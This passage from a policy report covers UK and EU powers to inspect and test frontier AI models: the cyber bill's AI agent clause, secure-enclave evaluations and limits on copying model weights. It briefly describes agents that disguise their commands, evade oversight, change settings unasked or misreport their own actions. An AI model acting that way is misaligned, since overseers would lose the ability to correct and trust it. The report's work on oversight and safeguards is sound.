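In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view of AI law as a whole. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to find and prevent faults.

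That objection also applies to access, because a regulator that inspects a hospital's AI tool will usually find only the contract, the hospital's own tests and what the supplier told the hospital.

### From a cyber bill to a clause about AI agents

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to protect the services people rely on every day and to improve national security, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), a set of factsheets from DSIT, the technology department of the time. The Bill originally dealt with cyber security rather than AI. It builds on 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends these rules to more companies, including data centres and firms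 that manage other organisations' IT.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment, proposed by some MPs, that would have let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. The amendment would have done little to help officials find out beforehand whether a model was likely to cause one.

The government was cautious at first. In early September it declined to support a separate bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would have banned the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026). On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to the Commons business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The White House's request to withhold new models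 from AISI became public the next day.

By 12 October the minister was more definite. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison suits supervisory access, but it also shows that AISI lacks a power the factory inspectors had. Although there were too few of them, they could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI, which has far more experts, has to ask developers for access.

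In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the minister, Narayan, said his aims for the Bill included finding and reporting near misses, reducing risks that spread across organisations, and investigating AI incidents properly so that others can learn from them. The Cabinet Office added that the government was concerned about loss of control, meaning autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. It promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

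### What the AI agent clause would allow

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The detailed rules will come in later regulations, after consultation with industry.

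The clause lets ministers make regulations about incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent, but it does not itself require developers to hand over a model. The regulations could provide for inspectors who can enter and search premises, have tests carried out and interview people, and could set penalties for companies that do not comply.

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to help balance its network, and the agent starts changing settings without being asked. Under such regulations, an inspector could visit the company, collect its logs and ask the engineers when they first noticed the changes. The inspector could then have the agent run on a copy of the network to see whether it does the same thing again. Documents often can't show this, since the agent's own account of its actions may be wrong.

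The clause leaves ministers to define loss of oversight and loss of control, which are different. Staff have lost control of an agent if they can see what it is doing but cannot stop it, and they have lost oversight if they could stop it but do not know what it is doing. In the Hugging Face break-in, some agents disguised their commands. Depending on the definition, loss of oversight could begin with the first disguised command, or only once the agents had reached another organisation's systems. The first reading would let an inspector step in much earlier.

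The definition of an agent also matters. A system that controls a computer for hours is clearly an agent, but companies also use the word for chatbots that can look something up or book a meeting. A wide definition would cover much modern software, while a narrow one could soon leave out new kinds of system. Ministers can change regulations faster than an Act, which is a reason to put definitions in regulations. However, Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations as a whole, so MPs who objected to one definition would have to vote against the rest as well.

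The Bill began in the Commons (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*), so MPs must agree to the Lords' changes before it can become law. Even then, the inspection powers would need regulations.

### Whether the clause is narrow

The government described the AI measures as narrow in a factsheet of 3 November, but its critics think the measures could reach AI developers anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models. She also objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such an important power.

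Smith's argument about the Bill's reach depends on its rules for critical suppliers. A regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if essential services depend on it heavily enough. She writes that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, or built something on an open-weight model, the model's developer could come within the Bill under these rules.

Narayan, the minister, had already made a similar point about suppliers in general when MPs examined the Bill in committee in February. He told them that size was an imperfect measure of risk, so the supplier provisions could bring in smaller companies (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). Although he was not discussing AI agents, his reasoning would not exempt an AI company.

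Under the Bill as the government introduced it, a company whose model is used by a regulated organisation would be a critical supplier only if it supplies goods or services directly to such an organisation and relies on its own network and information systems to do so. A failure of those systems must also be capable of disrupting the service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

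A developer whose model runs an electricity company's control room from the developer's own servers could meet this test. The test would be much harder to apply to a developer in China whose model the electricity company had downloaded. The two may have no contract, and a failure of the developer's computers would not affect a model running in Britain. Smith's reading therefore goes further on open-weight models than the supplier rules easily support, though new regulations might define the relationship differently.

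The government has the better case on what triggers the powers. They require a loss of oversight or control that involves an agent. They would not cover a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions on request, because that model is dangerous but not out of control. The clause also would not help an official who only suspected that a new model had a dangerous ability and wanted to find out.

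The clause is narrow about what can trigger an inspection, but it allows broad discretion over what follows. Each side has been describing only one of these features. Entry, search, tests and interviews are strong powers, and regulations could make them strong enough to obtain evidence that AISI has never had. The first draft of the regulations will be much better evidence of the clause's reach than either side's account.

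The trigger would leave out cases like two from 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but there was no known incident involving an agent in a British essential service, so inspectors would have had no obvious ground to demand the model. The Hugging Face break-in did involve agents out of control, but OpenAI was running a test, and Hugging Face is not a British essential service. Inspectors could investigate a similar incident only if regulations covered incidents outside essential services. The EU can evaluate a model for systemic risk without such an incident, and its list of what officials can ask to see is wider.

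Requiring companies to report near misses, such as an agent that nearly escaped, could make the British power more useful, because inspectors might then examine the agent before it harmed anyone. The minister has said he wants such reports. Developers would have to report as well as operators, because developers' staff are more likely to see early failures.

Telecompaper notes that an amendment to the Bill also limits international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States. If this applied to inspectors' findings, British officials could discuss an incident with American and European colleagues, but a developer might worry about how many governments would see its records.

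### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted Parliament to go further. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

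The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work and wants the government to protect its access and talent. It identifies three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public authorities and a company disagree about safety. The events of September had already shown that access before release was not guaranteed. Even if every developer gave AISI everything it asked for, there would still be no guarantee of action when a company and the authorities disagreed.

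The missing power over model access, the second of the report's ten gaps, is hard to separate from several others. A right to test a model would provide evidence, but someone would still have to check the company's own claims, decide what evidence is enough for a release, and have the power to stop the release if the evidence fell short. The report lists independent verification, safety evidence before release, and the power to restrict or halt deployment as separate gaps. It also lists mandatory incident reporting, which the AI agent clause might partly provide.

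On 12 October, Narayan told developers in the Cabinet Office announcement, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A company that released a system despite a disagreement over whether it could control the risks would not break any British law on frontier AI.

The committee recommends measures for each gap as part of a combination of five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for people harmed by AI, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It thinks each approach has limits on its own, and asks ministers for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws will fit together.

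A duty to prevent harm could partly substitute for a right of access. A developer that might later have to prove it had taken reasonable care would have a reason to invite outside testers and keep good records. But a court would normally apply such a duty after something had gone wrong, and a company could choose a lenient tester. An authority that wants to check a model before release still needs its own right of access.

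The government normally answers select committee reports within two months, so its response to this one would be due by mid-January 2027. In December, Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing before release, which strongly suggests that the government will reject the committee's recommendations on model access. It could still accept others, such as incident reporting, that do not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

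### Which body should hold a power of access

Supporters of a new law disagree about whether AISI should enforce it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that critics of regulation misunderstand what AISI is for. The institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk, but has no power to act if the developer refuses. He would regulate models themselves, with measures ranging from better safeguards to blocking some models from being built.

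The Tony Blair Institute also supports a narrow law on frontier AI but thinks AISI should stay out of enforcement, because becoming a regulator would threaten its reputation as a trusted source of expertise. The institute would instead make AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. Some developers have voluntarily given AISI deeper access, which lends some support to the institute's concern.

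Parliament could separate testing from enforcement by giving AISI a legal right to test models and a duty to report serious dangers, while another body decided whether to impose penalties. This would not fully preserve AISI's present relationship with developers, since their engineers would know that AISI might pass on what they told it. But developers already work with METR, which publishes conclusions they dislike, and a company's cooperation offers limited reassurance if it depends on the tester being unable to act on the results.

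The Tony Blair Institute also wants the law to leave technical details, such as thresholds, test measures and the form of model access, to be decided later. The government has done much the same with the AI agent clause. Deciding how much to leave is difficult. An Act could guarantee access before release and let regulations define which versions of a model the developer must supply. If the Act left the guarantee to regulations as well, MPs would be approving a power without knowing whether it allowed the kind of test AISI does now.

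### Whether regulation delays new models

Opponents of further regulation argue that it will lead companies to release models later in the UK, or not at all. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes the UK's delays to regulatory friction.

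Defenders who got frontier AI tools late would have less time to fix vulnerabilities. Smith points to a vulnerability that someone found in October with OpenAI's tools. It was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind 70% of websites. The British government also has an interest in early access. Narayan told Parliament that government staff in two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code. The government is now extending the work.

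The figures are less useful for predicting the effect of a British law on access. The UK had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot have caused its 7%. Data protection or online safety rules might have caused some of the delays, but a company can also launch first in its largest market because its customers and support staff are there. The four-percentage-point gap between the UK and the EU cannot simply be attributed to the AI Act either, because the EU also has its own competition rules for large digital platforms, and companies may expect its regulators to be stricter.

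American policy is another cause of delayed access. At a hearing on 8 July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed British access to some models (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Repealing British rules would not have reversed the US government's June order on Anthropic's models.

A percentage of delayed releases also gives a two-week wait for a minor update the same weight as the permanent absence of a company's best model. To judge the burden of regulation, it would help to know how long the delays lasted, which models they affected, what reasons the companies gave, and how many of the delayed models had a fault that was corrected during the delay.

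The committee makes the opposite economic argument, that people and businesses will use AI more if they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade, which could be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. These estimates measure the benefits of AI, not how much a testing law would add to trust, and the delay figures don't measure how much such a law would reduce those benefits.

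How Parliament designed the law would probably matter more than whether it passed one. A duty to wait for official approval could hold up every British launch if AISI were short of staff. A duty to give AISI access a fixed number of days before launch, but not to wait for its verdict, would delay developers much less, because AISI could test while they finished their own preparations. Companies could still avoid that duty by launching everywhere except Britain, and that threat is more serious for a small market than for the EU.

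## The security risks of access and how to reduce them

A public authority that tests a frontier model becomes another target for anyone trying to steal it. The added risk depends on what the authority receives and where it runs its tests. An arrangement that protects the developer well can expose the authority's own secrets.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

Theft of the weights would do the most lasting damage, because the thief could run the model indefinitely and train away its refusals. An authority that holds a copy of the weights creates this risk directly. Officials who run their own code on the developer's machines create a smaller risk, since a program that can read the weights could also send them out. An ordinary interface does not reveal the weights, though someone who collects enough answers can train a cheaper model to imitate the original.

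A model with its safeguards turned off is dangerous even if the weights never leave the developer, because anyone with a login to just a simple remote interface can ask it for help with a cyberattack.

Trade secrets leak mainly through documents, source code and conversations with staff. A rival would usually learn more from a description of how the company trained the model than from thousands of the model's answers. Output probabilities and internal activity also reveal something about the model's size and design.

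Test results can be dangerous too. Officials who write up a test have to keep a record of any previously unknown flaw the model finds in widely used software, and of any wording that defeats a product's safeguards. This risk arises under every arrangement, because the authority produces the results itself.

The authority also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that can read them may train the next version of the model on them. Replacing a set of expert questions about biology or hacking can take months, and some of the questions would be useful to criminals. *Position* (2025) calls for protection on both sides and argues that current methods do too little to protect mutual privacy, especially the evaluator's.

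Models with published weights avoid most of these problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are testing Chinese models of this kind. Both bodies can run such models on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the questions. A thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights, since anyone can download them, but the test results would still need protection.

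### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented case from 2026 involved an evaluation contractor. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported the incident two weeks later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that runs evaluations for Anthropic.

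The group still had to find the model. According to Fortune (2026), its members guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly afterwards, though not for cyberattacks.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group had access. Anthropic said at the time only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Nobody reported that the group had taken the weights.

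An authority could suffer the same kind of breach, because it also relies on staff and contractors with logins. Protecting the weights better would not have helped, since the group only needed to use the model. It would have helped to tie each login to a named person and device, and to investigate whenever an account connected from somewhere new. Those checks depend on security logs, so the Commission should be reluctant to use its power to disable logging.

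Governments lose sensitive data as well. In May 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice disclosed that attackers had downloaded a large amount of personal data about people who had applied for legal aid since 2010. The breach shows why a developer would ask for security details before handing anything over, although the Legal Aid Agency's ageing systems are a poor guide to how well AISI protects a model. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked about security in the spring, the Commission promised only to take the necessary precautions.

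### How strong the protection needs to be

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published five security levels for model weights in 2024. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers, and SL5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

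Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, apply a matching scale of attackers to remote testing and add a second scale for how deliberate an attacker has to be. If an evaluator accidentally posts an access key online, a hobbyist could use it without any planning. Stealing secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing takes a determined attacker with a state's resources. These placements are based on judgement, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that an authority should deal with careless handling of keys and passwords before it spends money on exotic threats.

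Not all developers describe their security on RAND's scale. When Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop a state that singled the company out. This level of protection is roughly SL3. The Commission's August 2026 questions about theft should have produced newer accounts from several companies, but the Commission has not published the answers.

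An authority that receives the weights needs to protect them at least as well as the developer does, since a thief will choose the easier target. Each additional holder adds risk, even if all are equally careful. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year, sharing them with five authorities raises the chance of a theft from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. The EU has 27 member states, so giving every interested authority a copy could quickly become dangerous.

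### Four ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | What officials can do | What the developer risks | What the authority risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Ask questions and set tasks; see probabilities or fine-tune if the developer adds those functions | Misuse of a stolen login, especially to a safeguards-off version | The developer reads the tests |
| Staff on the developer's premises | Potentially anything an employee can do, including reading records and questioning engineers | Officials learn trade secrets | The developer watches the tests; staff lose their independence |
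| Secure enclave | Run programs that both sides have approved | A flaw in the hardware or in an approved program | The developer reads the program, though not the test questions |
| Copy of the weights | Run any test at any time, without the developer's help | Theft from a second site | Very little exposure of its tests, but full responsibility for security |

A remote interface is the easiest to set up and is good enough for many tests of dangerous abilities. Officials can also use it for deeper work if the developer lets them send code to run on the model.

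For security, Tlaie and Farrell preferred testing on the developer's premises, where the weights and training data stay under close control. In 2025 they considered this unfeasible as a general rule. A government may regard foreign inspectors as an intrusion or suspect them of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under agreed rules. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime. METR's six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that such visits can work, but METR is a private American organisation and OpenAI invited it.

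Holding a copy gives officials the most independence, but it is expensive. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the authority would need at least 13 of them to load the model, and more to test it at a useful speed. The authority would also need a new copy for each important update.

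An authority can answer most of its questions without its own copy of the model. The strongest reason to demand one would be a suspicion that the developer was interfering with tests run on the developer's machines, but a secure enclave may address that suspicion with less risk.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation without letting the machine's operator read the data inside. Officials could bring their questions and the developer could bring its model, and neither would see what the other had brought. A test arranged in this way has seven steps:

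1. The developer and the authority each keep their real material on their own server and share a made-up stand-in with the same format.
2. An official writes the test program using the stand-ins, and sets rules for what may enter the enclave, what may come out and who may receive it.
3. Both sides read the program and the rules, and sign their approval.
4. The enclave proves which software it is running, a process called attestation. The hardware signs a digital fingerprint of each layer of software, and a checking service compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.
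5. Each side sends its real material to the enclave through an encrypted channel.
6. The program runs and sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients.
7. The enclave shuts down and removes whatever data is left.

Attestation makes the arrangement trustworthy. If a cloud company secretly added software to copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the developer would refuse to send them. Both sides still have to trust the chip makers and whoever runs the checking service.

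The enclave does not protect anyone from a bad program that both sides have approved. If a few lines buried in the test copied the weights into the results, the enclave would deliver the weights too. The developer therefore has to read the code closely, which may reveal how officials score the answers or what kind of deception they are looking for. Officials can limit this by keeping the sensitive parts of a test in the data, which the developer does not see.

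Officials also need to know that the developer has supplied the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a fingerprint of the model before the test. A match proves that nobody has swapped the file since the fingerprint was made, but an inspector would have to compare the supplied model with the one running on the company's public service to show that customers use the same one.

Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the inputs private, although in early 2025 they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they judged it far from ready for modern language models.

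### The trial with Anthropic and AISI

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the approach with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial as the first practical test between two organisations of the enclave built into NVIDIA's H100 chips.

Anthropic and AISI each ran a server for their own material, and OpenMined's software, PySyft, connected both servers to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with published weights, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions replaced AISI's confidential tests, so neither organisation put in anything secret.

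Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the program and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial's main finding was that people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement. At the same pace, running 100 different programs would take an evaluator almost 47 hours. Officials and developers could save much of that time by approving a type of program once and letting officials change only the questions.

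The trial left other problems unsolved. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture, which would be unacceptable for a secret model. Large models need many chips, and the timing of messages between the chips might reveal something about the model. Participants also found the security checks too technical. They asked for something closer to the padlock in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without the details.

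OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach its main goal, because neither side had confidential material to protect. A 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind reached that goal. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions. AVERI's questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers.

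In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present this as a way to stop developers from learning test questions in advance. They note that contracts and promises not to keep logs already protected outside testers' questions. The enclave adds technical evidence that the developer has kept such a promise, which is more useful to a regulator that suspects the company of breaking the rules.

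The pilot partly resolves Tlaie and Farrell's doubt about scale, since Google sells the model to customers. But Flash-Lite was the lightest model in a family that Google launched in 2025, and as far as the published accounts show, the evaluators only asked it questions and did not alter it or study its internal activity. Google also supplied the cloud service that hosted the enclave, so the evaluators depended heavily on the attestation. Evaluators can now question a commercial model confidentially, but deep testing of the largest models in an enclave remains unproven.

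Governments may soon have more guidance on secure evaluation, because NIST, the American standards agency, is working on methods with OpenMined and expects to use the results in voluntary standards.

For a regulator, the biggest drawback is that the developer must approve and sign every program, so it can delay an investigation by questioning each line. The AI Office could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for objections in its request for access, because a provider is not allowed to let technical constraints materially impede an evaluation.

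### Limiting the data that can leave

A much simpler protection is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model. Tlaie and Farrell recommend doing this and also isolating those machines from other networks.

Take the one-terabyte model again. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second, copying it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A theft that could have happened overnight would need three months, which gives a security team much more time to notice it.

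The slower connection would hardly affect an official who only needs the model's answers. If a test produced 300,000 answers of 4,000 characters each, at one byte a character, the text would total 1.2 gigabytes and take 2 hours and 40 minutes to send at 1 megabit a second.

Internal activity is much bulkier. A model with 100 layers might produce 10,000 numbers in each layer for every word, which comes to 2 megabytes a word at two bytes a number. Sending it would take 16 seconds a word, or about three hours for a 700-word answer. Officials who want to study a model's internals should therefore run the analysis next to the model and send out only the conclusions, which is also safer.

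A speed limit alone gives less protection than the 93-day figure suggests. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each could copy them in about 46 days. With ten connections, each with its own limit of 1 megabit a second, copying the uncompressed weights would take about nine days instead of 93, so the limit has to apply to all connections together. And a four-week evaluation could let out about 300 gigabytes, or 30% of the uncompressed model, without breaking the limit.

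A cap on the total data sent out closes most of that gap. A 10-gigabyte cap would let officials send out the text results eight times over, while a thief would get 1% of the weights. Neither kind of limit stops someone from carrying out a disk or misusing the model through a stolen login.

### EU confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It expressly protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as the effectiveness of inspections and national security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

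The Commission's regulation of 20 July 2026 on evaluations refers to Article 78, which extends the rules on necessity, security and deletion to the independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. Experts must therefore delete their data, although the regulation never mentions deletion. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate security. Experts must also observe the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on the Commission's own officials, which continues after they leave.

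A developer's rivals could try to get its secrets by asking to see the Commission's file, but only the company under investigation has the right to see it. Lawyers and experts acting for that company may have to read the most sensitive documents on the Commission's premises. If one of these advisers joins the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both the adviser and the company under investigation must tell the Commission.

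The authority's own tests also get some protection. The company's right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so officials can generally keep their plans and unused questions private. They can lose that protection for a test they need to prove a breach.

Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. AISI is not a regulator, so this clause probably would not let the AI Office send it a developer's test results. The two bodies may need the developer's permission to compare their findings on the same model.

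The main weakness of these rules is that they require "adequate" cybersecurity without setting a technical standard. An official could comply with Article 78 in good faith while protecting the weights far less well than the developer does. After a theft, the developer could sue the EU for damages, but a court could not retrieve the stolen copies. The Commission could give developers more reassurance by publishing the security level it will meet for each type of access.

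### Secrecy and freedom of information at AISI

AISI has no confidentiality statute of its own. It relies on its agreements with developers, the general law of confidence and the rules that bind all civil servants. The agreements cover sensitive work. Anthropic says AISI tested successive versions of the company's safeguards under one of them. A record of how testers defeated an early version could help criminals attack a later one.

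The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make certain damaging disclosures, including some about defence or international relations and those that would help someone commit an offence. This last category could include a working method for getting a model to help with an attack. The Act probably would not cover a company's plan for its next product, so a developer whose commercial secrets leaked would usually have to sue. But the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to take a trade secret for a foreign power.

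Because AISI is part of a government department, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask for information it holds. Several exemptions protect developers. AISI can refuse to disclose information that a company gave it in confidence if the company could successfully sue over its release. It can also withhold information if disclosing it would harm commercial interests or endanger national security, but in those two cases it must first weigh the public interest in disclosure.

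The exemption for information given in confidence fits a developer's own safety report well, because the developer supplied it. AISI's findings about the same model are largely its own work, so it would more often have to rely on exemptions that require weighing the public interest. A developer could not be certain that the public interest would favour withholding the findings, particularly if AISI had found a serious danger and the company had released the model anyway.

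A request for the dates on which AISI received each model would be harder to refuse than one for test results.

Strict secrecy can also hide wrongdoing. Tlaie and Farrell support confidentiality agreements with clear penalties, but warn that these agreements must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator who learns that a company has misled a regulator should be free to tell the regulator, whatever the agreement says.

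### Hungary's proposal for resident safety teams

Hungary published an informal discussion paper in October 2026 proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the experts could take part while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the risks and could intervene, if necessary by slowing or stopping development of a model they considered dangerous.

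Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He pointed out that Dario Amodei had just called for independent outsiders to take part in development and testing. But Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

The security case for resident teams is good because the weights would stay on the developer's systems, so the EU would not create a second copy that could be stolen. Experts could read sensitive records on the company's own screens and ask an engineer about an odd result the same day. They would also see models that the company uses only internally, long before the AI Office would learn of them through a release.

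The experts would still be insiders with valuable access. A foreign intelligence service could bribe one of them or steal a login, so each expert would need to be security vetted and given only the access their current task required. The company could also watch much of what the experts did, so they could run their most sensitive tests in an enclave and discuss their suspicions away from its office.

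US law could suddenly end the arrangement. The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would also have shut out European experts working at Anthropic. The EU would need to reach an agreement with the US government, as well as with the developers, before a crisis.

The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to place staff permanently inside a company, let alone to stop it from developing a model that has never reached the EU market. Companies could agree to host a team, but they could later ask it to leave. Giving a team the binding powers Tanács wants would require new legislation. Even then, a developer with no EU office might ignore an order to stop unless it wanted to keep selling in Europe.

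Resident experts might also become too sympathetic to the company. They would eat lunch with its engineers, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work there one day. The AI Office's short contracts increase this risk, because an expert who will soon need another job may hesitate to block a product from the most obvious future employer.

Regulators in other industries accept this risk and try to manage it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants but generally limits them to seven years at one site. AI experts should move much sooner, perhaps after a year, because a developer can release several generations of models in that time. The EU could also ban them from joining the company for a period after they leave, and have colleagues in Brussels decide whether to act on the experts' findings.

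That last safeguard would address a problem in the Hungarian design. Experts who take part in development may help choose the safety measures they later have to judge. If they had advised a company to use a particular filter, they would find it awkward to report that it did not work. The EU should let resident staff observe, test and ask questions, but leave design decisions to the company and enforcement to other officials.

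Martino Lena also warns that additional experts inside a company may still judge its models by the company's own standards, such as its definition of harmful behaviour or of a conclusive test. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies make such choices, so that they have to explain each choice and officials can compare their answers. A resident team with that list could ask every developer the same questions, and would notice sooner if it had begun to accept one company's habits as normal.

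Staffing would limit the scheme at first. Placing four experts at each of five developers would take 20 people, more than half the number who worked in the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit in July. The EU could start with one or two developers that volunteer and send experts for the weeks before a major release, when officials most need to see the tests and the company can still change the model.
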